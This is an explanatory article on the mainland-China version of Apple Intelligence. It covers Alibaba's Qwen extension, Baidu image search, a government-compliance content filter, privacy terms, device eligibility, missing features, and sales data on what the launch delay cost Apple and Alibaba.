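Compose with Qwen can also produce pictures. These probably come from Alibaba's Tongyi Wanxiang, which also appears in the iPhone's network access permits, but Apple has not confirmed the source.

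Siri can also pass drafting requests to Qwen, but only with the user's permission. When 爱范儿 asked for a four-day itinerary in Jiuzhaigou, a nature reserve in Sichuan, Siri asked to use Qwen and prompted the tester to sign in. If the user refuses, Siri does not answer the question. Once the tester agreed, the answer arrived in seven or eight seconds, but it was little more than an outline and much worse than the answers in Qwen's own app. Alibaba may use a smaller model for Siri to keep it fast, or instruct the model to be brief, but neither company has explained the difference.

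| | Notification summary | Draft from Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Apple's model for mainland China | One of several Qwen models |
| Where it runs | On the iPhone | On Alibaba's servers |
| Permission | Turn on Apple Intelligence once | Enable the Qwen extension; Siri also asks before passing on a request |
| Account | No Qwen account | Qwen account or Apple account |
| What leaves the phone | Not the messages; possibly anonymous statistics | The instruction and any text, picture or file the user submits |

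### Is Qwen the foundation or an extension?

Wang Xiaojie, an AI expert at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Xinhua that a top global hardware maker was for the first time using a Chinese model as the "primary system-level AI backbone" in the Chinese market. But Apple says in its Chinese press release that Apple Intelligence runs on generative models Apple built, and that Qwen is used in some of its experiences, according to 极果's *国行Apple智能来了！能用哪些功能，哪些手机可升级，一文看懂* (2026).

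A user who never enables Qwen loses Compose with Qwen, Visual Intelligence's answers about objects, and Siri's answers to harder questions. Notification summaries, live translation, basic rewriting and the tool that removes people from photographs still work. By this measure Qwen is an extension, with the same role that ChatGPT has in other countries. Wang is right that Apple has built Qwen into the system, because people can use it without opening a separate app, but "primary backbone" better describes Apple's model.

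Alibaba reportedly helped Apple train the China-specific model that Reuters described in August 2026, so Alibaba's contribution may still be substantial. TechNode's *Apple reportedly trains China-specific AI model with Alibaba’s help* (2026) describes the model as supplementing Qwen rather than replacing it. Apple and Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

The plan for the Chinese version already included Apple's models in February 2025. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Plan for China Detailed in New Report* (2025) summarises a Bloomberg report from that month that Alibaba would build software to "analyze and modify" them.

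According to 爱范儿's *国行iPhone用上AI不远了，揭秘苹果如何打造“中国特供”模型* (2026), Reuters did not say whether Apple had started from Qwen's weights. Apple's phrase "built by Apple" does not settle the question, because Apple also calls its latest international models its own, even though it trained them with Google, using Gemini models and Google's cloud. 爱范儿 suggests that Alibaba may have played a similar part in China, for example by preparing Chinese text, providing computing power, testing the model or generating training data. Apple could also have used a larger model's answers to train a smaller one that fits on a phone.

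If Apple's model derives from Qwen, Wang's description would be much closer to the truth. For now, the evidence that Alibaba helped train the model comes from three anonymous people, and there is no public evidence about the model's starting point. The CAC registration is in the name of Apple's Shanghai company and is separate from Qwen's. It shows which company answers to the regulator for the service, but not how Apple made the model.

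The model in the beta is very likely the one Reuters described, since both are Apple models made for mainland China. This is not certain, though. Hüber notes in *Qwen-Chatbot* that Apple has not explained what part the model from the August report plays in the announced features.

Apple needs a cloud partner partly because models that run on a phone are small. One of Apple's international on-device models has 3 billion parameters. Another has 20 billion but activates only 1 to 4 billion for each request. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion for each token. A small model can summarise a conversation already on the phone, but it can't hold nearly as much knowledge as a large one about subjects such as hotels in Sichuan. Neither company has said whether iPhone users get a model as large as Qwen3.8-Max.

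### Baidu's part

Baidu's remaining role is image search in Visual Intelligence, which users open by holding the camera button. At the bottom of the screen, they can ask a question, translate text or search. Qwen answers the questions. DoNews suggests pointing the camera at an English menu and asking which dishes suit someone who doesn't eat seafood. The search button finds similar pictures on the web, using Baidu by default.

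Baidu's role is smaller than the press once expected. Bloomberg reported in February 2025 that Baidu would handle entire features, such as Visual Intelligence, but Alibaba now provides the part that understands a picture and discusses it. 爱范儿 also found that apps on the phone could appear as alternatives to Baidu for searches, including the shopping app Dewu, which looked for similar products on sale, and Guitar Wiz, which looked up chords.

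An image search has to send Baidu the picture or data derived from it. Apple does not seem to have explained whether users must agree to this first, or what Baidu may keep. This matters because Baidu's wish to keep iPhone users' data was reportedly one reason it lost the main partnership.

### The security mechanism

A filter checks what Apple's on-device model produces in mainland China. Apple calls it a "security mechanism" in text that a developer found in the fifth beta of iOS 27. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that the filter is meant to meet the Chinese government's content requirements.

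Bloomberg named Alibaba as the company building the filter, but Apple has not named it. TechNode's *iOS 27 Beta Code Points to China-Specific Apple Intelligence Setup* (2026) describes text in the beta that mentions only a local company. Alibaba is the most likely provider, because it is Apple's main partner and no other company has been publicly linked to the work. But the only evidence that directly names Alibaba dates from early 2025, and Apple's plans have changed since then.

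How the filter works is mostly unknown. It may block a request before it reaches the model, check the finished answer, or do both. The phrase "analyze and modify" could also mean that Alibaba changes the model itself. Apple has published no list of forbidden subjects. Even a notification summary could trigger the filter, for example if a news app's notifications mention a banned topic. The phone might then show the original notifications without a summary, or leave out the sensitive part, but no source reports which.

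According to the text in the beta, the phone downloads the filter and updates it automatically, so the provider could change it without waiting for a new version of iOS. iDownloadBlog's *Apple testing iOS 18.6 with possible Apple Intelligence features tailored for China* cites a *South China Morning Post* report that the Chinese government will be able to request changes through Alibaba when it wants to alter the information users receive. If both accounts are right, a new restriction could reach phones within days or even hours. Improvements to Apple's models may take longer because they reportedly need the government's approval.

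The text in the beta also states that the phone processes requests itself and sends them neither to Apple nor to the local company behind the mechanism. Apple collects information anonymously and shares it in aggregate. TechNode doesn't report what this information is or who receives it. It might be a count of how often the filter activates, from which the authorities could learn something about the population without identifying anyone.

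This assurance can only apply to Apple's on-device features. If Alibaba provides the filter, it also receives every request that a user passes to Qwen, so a claim that it receives none would be false for the extension. Apple may have changed the text since August, when the Chinese version was unfinished.

Requests to Qwen are subject to separate controls. Alibaba offers Qwen to the public under its own CAC registration, so it has to keep Qwen's answers within Chinese rules both in its own app and in Siri. The filter on Apple's model still applies to users who avoid the Qwen extension, and those who use the extension may encounter both sets of controls.

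Beta users don't seem to have published any credible test of the filtering. 爱范儿 asked for travel plans, rewrote a message about a late assignment and removed objects from photographs, while DoNews described office writing, menus and emoji. Neither reported trying a politically sensitive question. The accidental release in March didn't last long enough for careful testing, and it might not have had the same filter.

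The criticism of the filter is therefore about its design. MacRumors describes it as a layer that lets the government direct what people see without their knowing it. That may be only partly true. If Apple shows users the text from the beta, they will know that a local company's "security mechanism" is on their phone, but they will have little idea from the name what it does and won't know which answers it has changed. Neither Apple nor Alibaba appears to have replied publicly to this criticism.

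### What Alibaba can do with requests

In October, Alibaba promised not to train its models on requests or answers, and said that users can choose what information to share. Apple had used stronger wording in its short-lived August guide for Mac users, which according to MacRumors said that Alibaba was barred from using submitted material to train or improve its models. This suggests that the limit is part of Alibaba's agreement with Apple, which is not public. If so, Alibaba can't drop it on its own.

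A promise not to train on requests still allows Alibaba to store them. 爱范儿 reports that people who sign in with a Qwen account can see their requests from Siri and Writing Tools in the Qwen app, so Alibaba must store at least those. It is unknown how long Alibaba keeps them. Stored requests are also subject to the concern raised in Washington that Chinese authorities could demand customer data.

ChatGPT users outside China can use the link without an account and with their IP address hidden. Qwen users seem to lack this option, since all the descriptions of the Qwen extension involve signing in. Someone who signs in with an Apple account can hide their email address from Alibaba, but their requests are still connected to an account. Apple has not said whether it also hides Qwen users' IP addresses.

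In *Apple reveals how Siri AI features work in China*, Lovejoy saw the need for a Qwen account as a sign that Chinese users would have weaker privacy. Lovejoy compared Qwen with the Gemini-based models that Siri AI uses outside China. Those models run on Apple's Private Cloud Compute or on Google servers with similar protections, so neither Apple nor Google can see what users ask.

The worry about accounts is reasonable, but the comparison is not quite fair. Qwen replaces ChatGPT, an outside service that also receives users' requests, and is unrelated to Siri AI, which is missing from the Chinese version. Lovejoy also wrote that Chinese law permits only Chinese AI models, and inferred that this is probably meant to let the government monitor usage. The claim about the law is hard to reconcile with the CAC's registration of Apple's own service in July, unless Apple's model counts as Chinese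 because of Alibaba's help.

Private Cloud Compute does not appear to be part of the Chinese release. BGR reported in June 2025 that Chinese server features would instead rely on Apple's local iCloud partner, the company that runs Apple's online storage service in mainland China. No known Apple publication about the current version mentions this arrangement, and the CAC registered Apple's service as on-device.

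Apple's support page is consistent with this. It lists Siri AI, Image Playground and the new photo-editing tools among the features that rely on server-side models, and none of these is in the Chinese version. The iCloud route may therefore have been an early plan that Apple dropped, or one it is keeping for later features. It is unclear what a mainland iPhone does with a request that is too large for its own model, such as a summary of a very long document. It may attempt the task anyway, refuse it, or suggest Qwen.

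极果 sensibly advises users to check whether the phone is asking for permission to use Qwen before they give the system a medical record, a contract or a private conversation.

### Who gets the Chinese version

The Chinese version runs on the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max, every model from the iPhone 16 onwards, the iPhone Air and the iPhone Duo, but not yet on the iPad, Mac or Vision Pro.

Whether a phone gets the Chinese or the international version depends on where its owner bought it, where it is, and the country or region of the Apple account. In early November, Apple used the first two criteria to explain which devices could not yet run Apple Intelligence in China, and those two criteria match the eligibility rules Alibaba gave Xinhua. 爱范儿 adds the rule for phones without an account.

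| Where the owner bought the iPhone | Apple account | Location | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | Any | Anywhere | Chinese |
| Elsewhere | Mainland China | Mainland China | Chinese |
| Elsewhere | Not signed in | Mainland China | Chinese |
| Elsewhere | Another country or region | Mainland China | International |

An American visitor with an American phone and account can therefore keep using the international version in Shanghai, but a Shanghai resident with a mainland iPhone cannot get it by travelling to Paris or signing in to a foreign account.

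The rules are less clear for someone who bought a phone abroad but uses a mainland account. According to 爱范儿, the Chinese version stays in place when its users travel. But Apple's wording for phones bought abroad applies only while the user is in mainland China, which suggests that the international features might return once they leave. Apple wrote that before the beta came out and may still clarify it.

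Users also have to choose a supported language. 极果 cites a footnote in Apple's press release that requires both Siri and the device to be set to "English and Chinese (simplified)". Apple generally requires the two settings to match, so this presumably means both in English or both in simplified Chinese.

The features need a lot of storage. The first Chinese beta was a 12 GB download, according to 爱范儿, and each language for live translation needs about 2 GB more. Worldwide, Apple requires up to 8 GB on most supported iPhones and up to 14 GB on the iPhone Duo, the iPhone Air and the Pro models from the iPhone 17 onwards. Apple may set a lower figure for mainland phones, since they run fewer features.

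### Features included and missing

Apple says China will get a "core set" of features, and that new ones will not be available there while the company works through regulatory requirements. The core set is mostly what Apple offered elsewhere in 2024 and 2025.

| Area | In the Chinese beta | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Siri | Typed requests, better handling of unclear speech, Qwen extension | Siri AI and the separate Siri app |
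| Writing | Rewriting, proofreading, summaries, Compose with Qwen | Automatic proofreading |
| Pictures | Clean Up, photo search in everyday language, memory movies, Genmoji | Image Playground, improved Clean Up, tools that extend or reframe a photo |
| Communication | Live translation, mail summaries, suggested replies, call and note summaries | Newer personalised replies |
| Notifications | Summaries, priority notifications, a mode that reduces interruptions | Combined alerts in the Home app |
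| Camera | Visual Intelligence with Qwen and Baidu | No specific omission reported |

Chinese users have the older version of Genmoji, custom emoji made from a written description, but there is no sign that they have the newer one. In October, Bloomberg expected the newer version to be missing, according to a MacRumors article that ChinaTechNews.com republished. Apple then included Genmoji in its announcement, and 爱范儿 used it in the beta. This need not contradict Bloomberg, because Apple's support page lists Genmoji among the features that date from iOS 26 or earlier.

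Bloomberg also expected limits on text generation. Apple's model can edit existing text, but users need Qwen to write a whole new email or article. Qwen's images also partly make up for the lack of Image Playground.

Some smaller features on Apple's worldwide list do not appear in reports of the Chinese release. They include Image Wand, which turns a rough sketch into a picture, and automatic sorting in Reminders. Apple may have left them out of its announcement for brevity. Others, such as the exercise coach Workout Buddy, which speaks only English, would be of little use to most Chinese customers.

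Apple's part of the system did better in early tests than Alibaba's. 爱范儿 praised live translation, which took less than a second and was accurate enough for everyday conversation. Clean Up worked well when the unwanted object was distant and the background simple, but left a blurred patch on grass and cobblestones. Apple's friendliest rewriting style still sounded stiff in Chinese. Siri still struggled with indirect questions and couldn't handle two tasks in one sentence, and Qwen's travel plan lacked detail. These are impressions of a first beta, and DoNews also reports crashes in the Photos app and a noticeably hot iPhone 16 Pro. Alibaba can improve Qwen's answers from its own servers, but better control of the phone will probably have to wait for Siri AI, which Apple has not yet released in China or the European Union.

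## What did the delay cost Apple and Alibaba?

The delay seems to have cost Apple little in sales. In the year to September 2026, its revenue in Greater China (mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan) rose about 28%, even though mainland iPhones still had no Apple Intelligence. Apple's weakest months came in late 2024 and early 2025, before the first expected launch date. Alibaba lost about 19 months in which iPhone users could have sent requests to Qwen. The companies have not published the terms of their agreement, so the value of that time is hard to estimate.

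### Apple's sales during the wait

Apple's financial year ends in late September, so fiscal 2025 began just before Apple Intelligence came out in the United States, and all of fiscal 2026 fell within the delay. In the table, revenue covers everything Apple sells in Greater China. Shipments are the research firm IDC's estimates of the iPhones Apple sent to sellers in mainland China.

| Quarter | Revenue, fiscal 2025 | Revenue, fiscal 2026 | Change | iPhones, fiscal 2025 | iPhones, fiscal 2026 | Change |
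|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December | $18.5bn | $25.5bn | +38% | 13.2m | 16.0m | +21.5% |
| January–March | $16.0bn | $20.5bn | +28% | 9.8m | 13.1m | +33.3% |
| April–June | $15.4bn | $18.8bn | +22% | 9.6m | 11.9m | +24.4% |
| July–September | $14.5bn | $17.5bn | +21% | 10.8m | 10.3m | −4.3% |

Revenue for the first three quarters comes from Apple's *FY26 Q1 Consolidated Financial Statements* and two later filings. The latest figure comes from Xinhua's *Apple reports revenue, net income growth in Q4* (2026). Three of the shipment figures (13.2, 9.6 and 11.9 million) were calculated from IDC's growth rates and market shares.

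Over the full year, Greater China revenue rose from about $64.4 billion to $82.4 billion, while Apple's total revenue rose 15%. Operating income in Greater China also rose, by 38% to $28.4 billion in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, according to Apple's *Q3 2026 Form 10-Q* (2026).

The latest quarter was more mixed. Revenue missed the market's forecast of $18.75 billion and was 6.8% lower than in the previous quarter, according to TechNode's *Apple’s Greater China revenue rises 21% but misses expectations* (2026). 凤凰网's *成本压顶，Q3中国手机出货大跌15.4%，华为成唯一双位数增长品牌* (2026) reports that iPhone shipments fell slightly, which IDC attributes to Apple releasing fewer models that autumn. The quarter also included only about a week of iPhone 18 sales, according to 金融界's *苹果新CEO首份财报* (2026). Apple still gained market share because the whole market shrank by 15.4%.

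Other research firms also found strong growth, but at different rates. For January–March 2026, Counterpoint estimated a 20% rise in iPhone shipments (Reuters' *Apple's iPhone shipments in China surge 20% in Q1, data shows* (2026)), while Omdia estimated 42%. Omdia and IDC both put Apple's shipments that quarter at 13.1 million iPhones, but for the same quarter a year earlier, Omdia counts 9.2 million and IDC 9.8 million.

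### Did missing AI hurt sales in 2025?

The claim that a lack of AI hurt Apple in China predates the Alibaba deal. In the summer of 2024, GZERO Media's *Why Apple’s having a rotten time in China* argued that Apple was losing market share because it had not put AI into its phones, while vivo and Honor, then the two leading brands, had. The research firm Canalys later estimated that iPhone shipments in China fell 25% in the last quarter of 2024. According to Wccftech's *iPhone Is No Longer The Best-Selling Smartphone In China*, the *Financial Times* named the absence of Apple Intelligence as a key factor.

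Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, made a similar argument in January 2025, telling CNBC that the iPhone 16 was selling better where Apple Intelligence was available than where it was not (AppleInsider's *The lack of Apple Intelligence in some regions is impacting iPhone sales*). Tarun Pathak of Counterpoint also blamed the phone's mixed reception partly on the absence of Apple Intelligence at launch (PYMNTS's *iPhone’s AI Limits in China Fuel 5% Sales Dip*).

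Apple's Greater China revenue fell 11% in October–December 2024. *China's Smartphone Shipments Outpace Global Growth With 3.3% Rise in First Quarter* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Cook attributed the fall to the missing AI features and changes in sellers' inventory. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush, attributed roughly half of it to inventory, Fortune (2025) reported. Ives also predicted double-digit growth from the June quarter as Apple Intelligence arrived in China.

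Cook was in a good position to know, but the comparison between regions is weak evidence because China differed from Apple's other markets in many ways, including the strength of Huawei. The missing features were also a convenient explanation to give investors, since it suggested sales would recover once the features arrived.

In IDC's *China Smartphone Market Grew 3.3% in 1Q25* (2025), analyst Will Wong blamed the fall in early 2025 on Apple's "premium pricing structure" and did not mention AI. In January, the Chinese government had extended its consumer subsidies to smartphones, offering a 15% rebate on devices priced under 6,000 yuan (about $820). TechNode's *Apple's China smartphone shipments fall 9% y-o-y in first quarter* (2025) explains that this excluded most iPhones. Apple's shipments fell 9% that quarter, while those of Xiaomi, which sells many cheaper phones, rose about 40%.

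Apple then cut prices so that some versions of the iPhone 16 and 16 Pro qualified for the subsidy. Apple's decline narrowed the next quarter, according to IDC's *China Smartphone Market Declined 4.0% in 2Q25* (2025). The phones still had no AI features, so the improvement supports the price explanation.

The argument about AI returned in October 2025, when Apple reported that Greater China revenue had fallen 3.6% in July–September, to $14.5 billion. Analysts had expected $16.4 billion. Invezz's *Apple's China sales slump 3.6% despite overall quarterly beat* (2025) linked Apple's difficulties to a widening AI gap and Huawei's resurgence. According to Capital Brief's *Apple shares swing as record sales, earnings beat offset by China miss*, Cook instead pointed to the late launch of a phone that uses only an eSIM, a digital SIM built into the device. A summary of Apple's investor call, published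 on the investment platform Longport, gives iPhone shortages as the main cause.

Revenue rose 38% in the next quarter, which fits Cook's explanation better. A shortage or a late launch mostly postpones purchases, whereas missing features would have kept putting buyers off. The double-digit growth Ives had predicted came without Apple Intelligence.

### The 28% rise in early 2026

Apple's *Q2 2026 Form 10-Q* (2026) confirms the reported 28% rise in Greater China sales, from $16.0 billion to $20.5 billion, in the quarter that ended on 28 March 2026. Some mainland users briefly gained Apple Intelligence by accident three days later, but even that was too late to affect the figure.

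Greater China grew faster than any of Apple's other regions in that quarter. Sales rose 25% in the rest of Asia Pacific (which excludes Japan), 15% in both Europe and Japan, and 12% in the Americas. By the reasoning Cook used a year earlier, Greater China should have done worse than the other regions because most customers there lacked Apple Intelligence. The 2026 result contradicts that reasoning, but the comparison is no better as evidence than it was in 2025.

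Apple attributes the rise to higher iPhone sales, helped by a stronger renminbi, which makes sales in China worth more in dollars. The currency can't have been the main cause, because IDC found that the number of iPhones shipped rose by a third. Several other causes are more important:

- **A better basic model.** The iPhone 17 had more storage and a better display than its predecessor at the same starting price, according to Omdia's analysis in MacTech's *Apple led the mainland China smartphone market with 16.5 million units shipped* (2026). IDC had already credited this model with attracting careful spenders when it went on sale in September 2025 (IDC's *China Smartphone Market Narrowed Its Decline to 0.6% in 3Q25* (2025)).
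- **Discounts.** Apple also cut the prices of the iPhone 17 Pro and Pro Max to keep sales going after the launch, as Wong and Guo (2026), in *China Smartphone Market Declined 0.8% in 4Q25*, report.
- **A weak year for comparison.** The first quarter of 2025 was Apple's seventh straight quarter of falling shipments in China, according to Reuters' *Apple's China smartphone shipments slide 9% in Q1* (2025).

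The role of subsidies is less clear. Counterpoint lists them among the reasons for Apple's growth in early 2026, along with the iPhone 17 and price cuts (MacTech's *Apple delivered the strongest growth among the top six smartphone brands* (2026)). But Wong and Guo found that subsidies were doing little for the market by the end of 2025. They faded further in the spring of 2026, yet iPhone shipments rose 24%. Subsidies therefore explain Apple's weakness in early 2025 better than its later growth.

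Memory chips also became more expensive, and from late March most Android phone makers raised prices or reduced specifications. Apple and Huawei kept their prices steady. Apple had signalled that its autumn phones would cost more, which led some people to buy an iPhone 17 early, according to IDC's *Why Huawei and Apple Grew While China’s Smartphone Market Fell Again* (2026). Some of the spring growth may therefore have come from sales that would otherwise have happened in the autumn.

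### Rivals that already had AI

Huawei's Mate 70 had AI features from November 2024, and by July 2026 Apple's Chinese competitors Huawei, Xiaomi and OPPO had all brought generative AI to their devices. ChannelNews' *Apple AI Tools Cleared For China Launch With Alibaba And Baidu* describes this as a disadvantage for Apple.

IDC's figures for April–June 2026 show no pattern of brands with these features gaining customers from Apple. That pattern should have appeared if the features strongly influenced what people bought.

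| Brand | Generative AI on its mainland phones | Change in shipments from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Yes | +19.4% |
| Apple | No | +24.4% |
| Honor | Yes | −9.5% |
| OPPO | Yes | −9.7% |
| vivo | Yes | −11.4% |
| Xiaomi | Yes | −21.7% |

The brands that declined included vivo and Honor, whose AI was thought to be drawing customers away from Apple in 2024. IDC said price was the main reason the market shrank despite new AI features. IDC analyst Arthur Guo said steady prices at Apple and Huawei gave hesitant buyers "a reason to go ahead and purchase".

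Huawei's shipments kept growing in July–September, rising 17.3% while Apple's fell 4.3%, according to IDC's *Rising Component Costs Push Smartphone Prices Higher* (2026). Steady prices and a wider range of phones helped Huawei, and its AI may have too, but IDC does not separate these effects.

### What Apple may still have lost

Apple might have sold even more with the missing features, so its growth does not prove that their absence cost it nothing. A small loss would also be impossible to see in these figures, though even 1% of Apple's Greater China revenue in fiscal 2026 would be about $800 million.

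But Apple could not always have met extra demand. Supply shortages slowed its shipment growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to IDC's *Huawei and Apple Support China Smartphone Market Resilience as Shipments Decline 3.3%* (2026). Apple Intelligence could have attracted more buyers that quarter, but many would have had to wait for an iPhone.

The best evidence that missing AI hurt sales comes from Cook's remarks about late 2024, and nobody expected a Chinese launch before May 2025. Any sales Apple lost in those months were lost because it had no approved Chinese version when Apple Intelligence first came out, not because of the later slip to December 2026.

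There is also little sign that Apple's existing customers left. Apple (2026) reported in November that the number of its devices in use had reached a record in every region. That number doesn't measure satisfaction, though, since someone who keeps an old iPhone for another year is still counted.

The delay could hurt Apple more if AI becomes a bigger reason to buy a phone. IDC thinks phones with AI agents could eventually start a new round of upgrades if the hardware, operating system, apps and models work closely together. The version Apple plans to release in December does not include Siri AI, so Apple may still be at a disadvantage in China if those upgrades come.

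### What Alibaba gained and lost

From February 2025, Alibaba could present itself as the company Apple had chosen over several others. This gave it some of the partnership's prestige without a finished product, so the delay took away little of that benefit. A working feature on millions of phones would still have been better publicity.

The amount of money involved is much less certain. The closest guide is the fee Apple was reportedly going to pay Baidu. Alibaba may have agreed to a similar fee, but its role is different, since it reportedly helped train Apple's own model and will also answer users' requests on its own servers.

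The cost of the delay to Alibaba depends on how Apple pays for those answers. If Apple pays for each request, Alibaba lost income every month. If Apple pays nothing, Alibaba has to pay for the computing itself and hope to benefit from the users. In that case, the delay may have saved Alibaba money and some of the computing power that Qwen's researchers were short of.

Alibaba's biggest loss was probably access to users. IDC's estimates imply that Apple shipped about 95 million iPhones in mainland China in the two years to September 2026. Some were older models that can't run Apple Intelligence, and many owners will never turn on the Qwen extension. Still, the potential audience is tens of millions of people, who could use Qwen without downloading its app. Alibaba would also have a direct relationship with those who sign in with a Qwen account.

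Alibaba could have used that help in early 2026, when its Lunar New Year campaign for the Qwen app barely narrowed the gap with ByteDance's Doubao. A 2025 launch would have put Qwen on iPhones before the campaign. That might not have changed the result, since people who already liked Doubao could have kept using it on their iPhones. But each month of delay gave people more time to get used to Doubao, and such habits are hard to change.

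### What the share prices can tell

Alibaba's shares rose on good news about the partnership. They gained almost 8.5% in Hong Kong on 12 February 2025, the day after the deal became public. On 15 July 2026, when the CAC announced that it had registered Apple's service, Alibaba's US-listed shares were up about 4% before the market opened, according to Tolomia.

The rise in February added about a twelfth to the value of all of Alibaba, including its online shops and cloud business, which is too much to be a sensible estimate of what Apple would pay. Investors were probably also revising their opinion of Qwen, because Apple had compared it with several other Chinese models. DeepSeek had drawn attention to Chinese AI a few weeks earlier, which may have made investors more enthusiastic.

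The July figure is even weaker evidence because it comes from premarket trading. Fewer people trade then, and prices can change quickly once the market opens. Share prices respond only to unexpected news, and investors had known about the partnership for seventeen months, so the gain may reflect relief that the launch could go ahead more than the value of the deal.

Alibaba announced the launch dates on Saturday 31 October 2026, when the stock exchanges were closed. Bloomberg had reported the December launch two weeks earlier, so much of the news was already known. The following Monday, Apple published its quarterly results, and its shares fell more than 4% in after-hours trading. 金融界 attributes the fall to worries about slower growth, memory costs and profit margins, so the fall is weak evidence of how investors valued the Chinese launch.

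Share prices are even less useful for measuring the cost of the delay, because there was no single day on which the market could react. Apple never announced that it had missed a date, so investors had to infer the delay from successive iOS updates.
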